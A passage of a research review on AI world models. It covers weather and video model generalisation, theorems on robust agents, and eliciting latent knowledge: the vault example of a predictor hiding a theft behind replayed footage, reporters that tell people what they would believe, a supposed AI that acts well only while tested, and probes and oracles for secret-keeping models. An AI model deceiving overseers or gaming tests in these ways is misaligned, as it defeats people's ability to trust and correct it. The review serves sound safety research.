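FourCastNet is an early model, and Sun and colleagues could only speculate that their result would apply to others. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), which has the same lead authors, examines newer models' forecasts of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm dropped an average of 60 millimetres of rain over a 100-kilometre square in 12 hours. The models' training data contained nothing above 33 millimetres for that area. GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, but FuXi's forecast stayed below the training maximum.

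The researchers distinguish two ways to forecast such an event. In extrapolation, a model learns from weaker events in the same place. In translocation, it learns from events elsewhere that were at least as strong and worked in the same way. Many storms of the Dubai type had brought as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers found evidence of translocation but none of extrapolation. The evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment because they didn't retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms, which would have been too expensive.

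This distinction matters for a dispute about record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physical model. Most of the AI models were more accurate on average, but HRES was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin, and Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

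Their critics reply that these AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40. If the high breaks the record, this forecast is 2 degrees too low, even though the forecaster knew the exact probabilities. HRES instead simulates one possible future, so it will sometimes forecast the record-breaking high. Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also selecting cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better. But an average and a single simulated future are still different kinds of forecast.

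A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), between 39 and 45 per cent of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the European centre's physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the two AI ensembles tested. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also found AI ensembles ahead on record heat and cold, with mixed results for wind. However, about 99 per cent of one model's advantage in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell. The model was better at avoiding false alarms, which is useful but doesn't show that it was better at forecasting the records themselves. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*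 (2026) finds that the ranking of physical and AI models depends strongly on how heavily a score penalises false alarms and misses.

The ensemble results are evidence against the claim that AI models cannot forecast weather that breaks local records. They do not overturn the cyclone experiment because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge, weather that breaks a record in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's training data.

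Forecasts of cyclones have also improved. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained a model on global weather and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European physical ensemble. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI models without this extra training. One located storms better than the physical ensemble in about 90 per cent of cases in 2025, but the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. Adding accurate records of strong storms to the training data is a sensible way to improve forecasts of such storms, but these results don't show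 how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in the database.

### Physics in generated video

Video models face the same issue with everyday mechanics. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated objects that moved and collided according to known laws. The generators were nearly perfect on new videos within the training range, and larger training sets helped with new combinations of familiar features, but they failed outside the training range. They seemed to imitate the most similar training example, with similarity depending most on colour, followed by size, speed and shape. A generator that had learned the law of motion would not need an object's colour to predict its movement.

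Commercial models trained on huge collections of real video have become far more convincing. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way that is consistent with gravity and momentum. But such a scene does not test the model in new conditions, since real videos contain many bouncing balls. The prompt may also explain some of the realism. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may make an apple fall because it represents the physics or because the text asked for a falling apple.

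Common benchmarks do not show whether a video generator has learned a physical law either. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical principles that it does not visibly break. A floating object would violate one of these, gravity, but an apple that fell at half the correct acceleration might well pass. *World Models*, a 2026 survey, concludes that current generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce the laws. To find out whether a generator has learned a law, researchers need to control the training videos, choose speeds or masses outside the training range, and measure the resulting motion, as Kang and colleagues did.

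### What an agent must know if it never fails

The experiments show that models can be accurate without being robust. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well under every relevant change must have learned what causes what.

In their setting, an agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, which earns it some utility. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. The environment is a network of variables in which an arrow from X to Y means X directly influences Y. A shift is an intervention that sets a variable to some value or remaps its values, or a random mixture of such interventions. If the agent's decisions are optimal under all these shifts, they determine the arrows and probabilities for everything that influences the utility. If its regret is small but not zero,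 its decisions determine an approximate network, which may omit some weak arrows and whose probabilities have errors at most proportional to δ.

A toy example shows how decisions can reveal causes. A rotor in an air duct turns half the time, the air moves half the time, and 80 per cent of the time they are either both moving or both still. The rotor could be a fan that moves the air or a windmill that the air turns. Both possibilities fit the data equally well, so a program that uses the rotor to predict whether the air is moving would be 80 per cent accurate in either case.

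Now someone turns the rotor with a motor. If it is a fan, the air moves with probability 0.8, but if it is a windmill, the probability remains 0.5. An agent has to say whether the air is moving and earns a point if it is right. To measure what the agent has learned, we add a second intervention: with probability m, someone also blocks the duct and stops the air. For a fan, the air then moves with probability 0.8(1 − m), so the best answer changes from "moving" to "still" at

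0.8(1 − m) = 0.5, or m = 0.375.

For a windmill, "still" is the best answer as soon as m is above zero. We can therefore infer both the direction of the arrow and the 0.8 figure from an agent that answers optimally for every m. The general proof relies on finding such points, where the best answer changes, across many mixtures of interventions.

The theorem assumes that each variable has a finite number of values, that the network includes all common causes, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the part of the environment that matters for its utility. This allows prediction tasks but excludes most tasks in which an agent acts step by step. The agent also needs a suitable policy for each shift, for instance because someone tells it what has changed. The result holds for almost all environments, but not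 for a few finely tuned ones in which a cause has no effect on expected utility.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the idea to agents that act step by step and can achieve many different goals. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with probability p. We let the agent choose between two goals for its next 100 presses, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. As we raise k, it switches from the second goal to the first when k is within 1 of 100p, so we learn p to within about 0.01. Goals that take more steps give a more precise estimate. An agent that is optimal only for immediate results need not have learned these probabilities. Judging by its title, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe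 everything.

These results are the strongest argument for accuracy, because they show that a sufficiently demanding kind of success does certify a world model. But as with exact next-token prediction, they concern what an outsider could reconstruct from behaviour. They don't show how a network stores the model, or that a simple probe could find it.

Ordinary benchmarks also fall far short of the theorems' conditions. The theorems' set of shifts includes every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, even those the agent cannot observe. A benchmark usually covers a few shifts and reports an average, which can hide a large regret on one of them. It also tends to compare models with one another, whereas regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy. An AI forecast may beat the leading physical model on record heat and still be far from the best forecast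 possible with the available information.

### Which changes a test has to cover

A deployment claim doesn't need every shift in the theorem. It needs the ones that deployment could bring. Suppose deployment will be some mixture of K conditions, in unknown proportions w₁, …, w_K, and that testers have measured the loss R_k in each. Then

R_Q(f) = Σ w_k R_k(f) ≤ max R_k(f).

The error rate in the worst tested condition therefore gives a guarantee that the average does not. For the second delivery program, that rate is 44.6 per cent. The guarantee covers only the tested conditions, so it does not extend to ice, or to snow combined with a road closure if the program responds differently to the combination.

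The cyclone experiments suggest how to draw up the list. To test whether a model will warn of Category 5 storms in a region that has never had one, testers can remove that region's strong storms from the training data. To test whether it will warn of storms stronger than any on record, they have to remove the strongest storms everywhere, since similar storms elsewhere would make the test too easy. Both tests evaluate a training procedure rather than the finished model, which will normally learn from all the data. Underspecification is a reason to repeat the tests with several random seeds and to stress-test the particular network that people will use.

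The list must also include changes that deployment causes. A model's own mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar situations, as with the taxi routes after a detour, and opponents may look for its rare weaknesses, as they did in Go.

Nobody has observations from a much warmer Earth, so researchers test climate emulators on simulated climates left out of training. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that such tests establish "fidelity to the reference, not to Earth". An emulator that passes deserves about as much trust in those conditions as the simulator it imitates, and simulators differ in how much warming they predict.

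### Accurate models and bad goals

Even a complete causal model would not make an agent safe. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that the true causal network is enough to identify the optimal policy for *any* utility that depends on its variables. The same knowledge therefore serves good and bad goals equally well, and a more accurate model makes an agent with a bad goal more effective.

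For example, two systems might use the same accurate cyclone model to decide when to order evacuations, one aiming to save lives and the other to keep the public's approval. Both would order an evacuation when a severe storm is certain to hit a city. When the chance is only 20 per cent, the second might not, because a false alarm would be unpopular. Testers could not distinguish the systems by measuring their forecasting skill or checking their decisions in clear-cut cases. They would need situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions. Even then, a system with a good enough model of its surroundings might recognise the test and act as the testers hope.

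## Can we get a predictor to report what it knows?

A system that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so testers cannot rely on its behaviour alone. They might learn more if they could get it to report the facts behind its predictions, including facts that nobody can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is also the title of their paper.

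### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an AI that operates the locks and machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that will follow. The system then searches for actions whose forecast footage people would rate highly. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the forecast footage. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond while the camera feed plays an old recording, and the footage would look perfect.

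Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly where they are not. But this training could produce either a direct translator, which converts the predictor's own information about the diamond into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

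| What happens | Footage shows | Can people check? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief starts a recording, then takes it | Diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |
| A thief starts a recording, but the theft fails | Diamond | No | "Yes" | "Yes" |

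The reporters differ only in the third row, which people cannot label. Both are perfect on the training cases and on any held-out cases of the same kind. Mistakes in the labels would favour the simulator, because it reproduces them. If people mislabel one case in a hundred, the translator disagrees with 1 per cent of the labels and the simulator with none.

People could stage thefts and label them correctly. That would rule out a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that checks for every trick a person could have thought of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody knows.

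Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that might favour the translator:

- A penalty on complexity might help because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows as the predictor becomes more complicated, and the model of human reasoning does not.
- A penalty on slow answers might help because a translator can reuse the predictor's work. But suppose a thief rigs the cameras first and decides later whether to steal. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it was clear that nobody would notice a theft.
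- A penalty on inconsistency might catch a reporter that admits tampering when it is visible and denies it in a nearly identical case where it is hidden. But a reporter might learn to keep its false answers consistent.

They found none of these sufficient in the worst case, but thought the last two might be improved. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

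### Three predictors with the same forecasts

A direct translator can report the tampering only if the predictor knows about it. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know, since otherwise it could not forecast what the rigged cameras would show. This argument from predictive accuracy does not always work. Suppose that the recording, once started, runs until the end of every forecast. Then at least three different predictors could forecast the footage perfectly in all four rows of the table.

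A *plain* predictor has one activation for whether the diamond is in the vault and another for whether the cameras are live. It predicts footage of an empty pedestal only if the cameras are live and the diamond is gone. Because it represents whether the diamond is there in human terms, a linear probe could read it. A direct translator would also be simple, so training has a good chance of finding one.

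An *atomic* predictor tracks the positions of atoms and the paths of light, and has no activation for the diamond. Its activations still determine whether the diamond is in the vault, because a diamond is an arrangement of atoms. A direct translator therefore exists, but it has to recognise that arrangement among a vast number of activations, so a human simulator may well be easier to learn.

A *shortcut* predictor records whether the cameras are live and tracks the diamond only while they are. Once a recording replaces the live feed, nothing that happens to the diamond can affect the footage, so the predictor stops tracking it. Its activations are then the same whether the hidden theft succeeds or fails, so no reporter could determine from them which happened. A reporter that answered anyway would be guessing or inferring the answer from the proposed actions itself.

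Held-out footage could not distinguish these predictors even if it included every row of the table. The coarse groupings in Othello raised the same difficulty, since a predictor of legal moves doesn't have to distinguish two full boards with different winners. Accuracy requires a predictor to track the diamond only if the diamond eventually affects the footage. If the recording stopped after an hour and the cameras went live again, a successful theft and a failed one would produce different footage. An exact predictor would then have to distinguish them, although a nearly exact one might not if such recordings were rare.

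Christiano and colleagues partly anticipate the shortcut predictor. Their informal signs that a model knows a fact include that the fact matters for its predictions and that some feature of its computation tracks the fact and improves those predictions. By these criteria, the shortcut predictor does not know whether the hidden theft succeeded, so ELK has not failed if the theft goes unreported. The predictor does know that the cameras are no longer live, and people would have enough reason to reject the plan if they asked about the cameras and the reporter answered truthfully.

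### When the concepts do not line up

The atomic predictor is an example of ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a model uses and those people use for the same situation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, published the ELK problem. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty of ELK as learning to map between the two sets of concepts. Christiano and colleagues do not think the atomic case is likely in practice. They worry more about predictors whose concepts are messy, with no short description in human terms, rather than finer or coarser than ours.

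A useful translation need not be perfect. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI whose model contains viruses. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, the AI should say miasma was present, since these people have been tracking the virus under that name. If a poisoner made the guests ill, it should say there was no miasma, even if the pattern of illness looked the same. ELK in their narrow sense requires good answers only to questions that already have a clear meaning for the people who ask them.

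Christiano and colleagues report that some researchers expect to recover human concepts without special methods. These researchers think that training on questions with known answers will generalise to harder ones, or that interpretability research will find the answers, so the hard cases of ontology mismatch will never arise. The natural abstraction hypothesis would support this view, because it implies that a capable predictor will probably have a concept like "diamond". Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible that the most natural way to answer a question is to translate what the predictor has already worked out. Other researchers expect the problem to arise only for superhuman systems, and hope that weaker systems, trained on tasks people can break down and check, will help to solve it first.

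This optimism is better founded for language models than for models trained on camera footage, because people use human concepts in nearly everything they write. But predicting what people write requires a good model of what they believe, including their mistakes. A language model may therefore contain both the material for a direct translator and most of a human simulator.

### Searching for truth without labels

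In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a model's knowledge without telling it which answers people think are right. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It trains a linear probe p on the model's activations to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalises assigning a probability of 50 per cent to everything. Across six language models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers.

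In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that features other than truth also satisfy these conditions. If h is any feature that is 0 or 1 for each question, setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms zero, so the method does not favor truth over any other such feature. When the researchers added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to each text, the probe often learned to detect which word they had added. When they added a fictional character's opinion, it often learned that opinion. The second result is a particular problem for ELK, because a simulated person's opinions can be just as consistent as the truth.

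Labels from cases that people can check help considerably. Also in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. The best probe, trained on Alice's prompts, recovered the right answers to much of what the models got wrong for Bob. It closed 89 per cent of the gap between the models' untruthful and truthful performance, or 75 per cent when the questions were harder than those used to train it. This is good evidence that a probe can recover knowledge missing from a model's answers. But these models resemble the plain predictor, because they needed the correct answers for Alice, and so training strongly favoured computing them in a form that a simple probe could read.

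### Do truth probes carry over to new questions?

More recent experiments show how easily a probe can learn something close to truth instead of truth itself. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements like those in their training data. But between layers 4 and 10, they scored false negated statements above true ones almost every time, with an AUROC near 0 (0.5 is chance).

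A score near 0 is more informative than a score at chance. Suppose a probe responds to whether a city and a country belong together. It will correctly label "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is in Japan" false, but it will also label "Paris is not in Japan" false, so it will score near 0 on negated statements. Probes from the early layers behaved this way, as though the word "not" were missing, while probes from the middle layers handled negation well. Accuracy on the original kind of statement could not have shown which layer to use, since the early and middle layers both did extremely well.

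*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion after testing probes across logical transformations and question-answering tasks: they can generalise reasonably well with limited supervision, which makes them promising for ELK. Both studies had to use statements whose truth people already know. They show that a probe trained on one kind of statement can work on another, but whether it would work on statements nobody can check remains untested.

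### Models that describe activations

A probe answers one question that researchers choose in advance. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add an activation vector v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

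h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The training set contained about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about instructions the model had received, classifying texts (including judging whether a statement is true), and predicting the words just before or after a passage.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models each hinted at a secret word without saying it. Others adapted their answers to the user's gender but denied knowing it, and others obeyed a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracles found the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined activations. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracles also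 did at least as well as the best text-only method, which had the model complete a user's message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

The oracles were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, so these results show generalisation. But the oracles are still far from reliable. Even when asked directly about the secret word, the oracle failed nearly four times out of five, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model might not know what to ask.

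Another test suggests that a model can produce a fact in answer to one kind of question without having it available for others. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave an oracle the activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracle identified facts such as the person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models themselves correctly answered over 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these people, but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

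Karvonen and colleagues also warn that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers and keeps only those that agree often enough. This should remove some lucky guesses, but it would not expose a human simulator, which could give the same wrong answer every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots, where they fail to put a particular concept into words even though it is present in the activations. An oracle's failure to mention a theft is therefore weak evidence that the predictor has no record of one.

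Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, as the reporter in the vault does. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced, avoid most of this supervision. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in ordinary English. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the verbaliser's reward as

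−2(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the original activation and the reconstruction. A description that leaves out important information should make the reconstruction worse.

This reward does not depend on whether a person would believe the description, which is an advantage over training on human answers. But a description can omit a small detail that matters a great deal and lose very little reward. Suppose the theft accounts for 0.1 per cent of an activation's squared length. A description that omitted only the theft would give a cosine of about 0.9995 and lose only 0.001 in reward. Human judgement also enters indirectly. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was unstable when both parts began as exact copies of the model, so they first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation.

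Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents given these descriptions beat other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without its training data. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could identify attributes of a text, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when given descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the text. However, the verbaliser may have done some of the inference itself, as a powerful probe can.

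The descriptions also contain errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that standard training made the descriptions better at predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. This is partly because the reconstructor makes a single guess. Imagine one description that fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another that fits a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best guess is 0 for both, with the same average squared error, so the reward cannot distinguish them. Lek and colleagues instead model the whole range of activations that a description fits. In three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

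*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese language models that censor some of what they know. These models make a more realistic test than a model trained to hide one word, because nobody designed their secrets for an experiment. To check their probes, the researchers first repeated an earlier test for deception in role-play on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe caught 86.7 per cent of the deceptive answers, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent on ordinary ones.

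But people can state a censored fact, just as they can state a secret word, a user's gender or an author's native language. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a method, so these experiments mostly test plain predictors that withhold something. They give good reason to think that hidden knowledge is often recoverable when people can put it into words, but they provide much less evidence about the atomic predictor.

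### Explanations that need no translation

The Alignment Research Center has since looked for an approach that would work even if nobody could translate the predictor's concepts. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to start with footage from cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault, and find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases. For a new plan, people would check only whether the predictor forecasts a diamond for the same reason.

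For an atomic predictor, π might be the explanation that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but π no longer explains it. The new explanation has to include the thief's effort to copy the diamond's appearance. We can notice this difference without finding the concept "diamond" in the predictor's activations.

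This approach might even work for the shortcut predictor, which forecasts a diamond for one reason when the cameras are live and for another when they are playing a recording. It would raise the alarm whether or not the hidden theft succeeded, which is reasonable because the recording doesn't show whether the diamond is still there. A new but harmless camera system might also change the reason for the forecast and cause a false alarm. The approach would fail if the predictor used the same computation for live and recorded footage.

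Early tests gave mixed results. Mallen and colleagues flagged untruthful behaviour in their quirky models with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of detectors and found that some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself has made little progress on the theory. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

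The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on finding the explanations themselves. Its *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it to estimate how the network will behave. Suppose that a network causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. If an explanation identified the three conditions, an algorithm could estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million runs in all.

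The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a method that uses a network's structure to estimate its average behaviour at least as well as random sampling can with the same amount of computing. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that clearly beat sampling for simple, wide networks with random parameters. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the method has to find. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms, because cryptographic techniques could in principle scramble a finished network so well that no practical analysis would reveal more than its inputs and outputs.

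Critics doubt that a search will find the right explanations. In the discussion of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, one commenter objects that ARC has not shown why a theory built on statistical independence should be the foundation for explaining networks. An ARC researcher concedes that the reply does not fully answer this objection, but points out that methods based on human-readable stories have so far rarely beaten simple baselines in practical tasks. A participant in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a problem more relevant to the vault example. A search for explanations has to devote its limited capacity to whatever matters for the network's performance, and scheming may not matter for performance. The difference between a safe diamond and a well-hidden theft could be irrelevant to performance too.

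Christiano rejoined ARC as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says its work rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less likely than not that finding them for neural networks will be practical. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, and regards the project as a backup in case more conventional methods fail.
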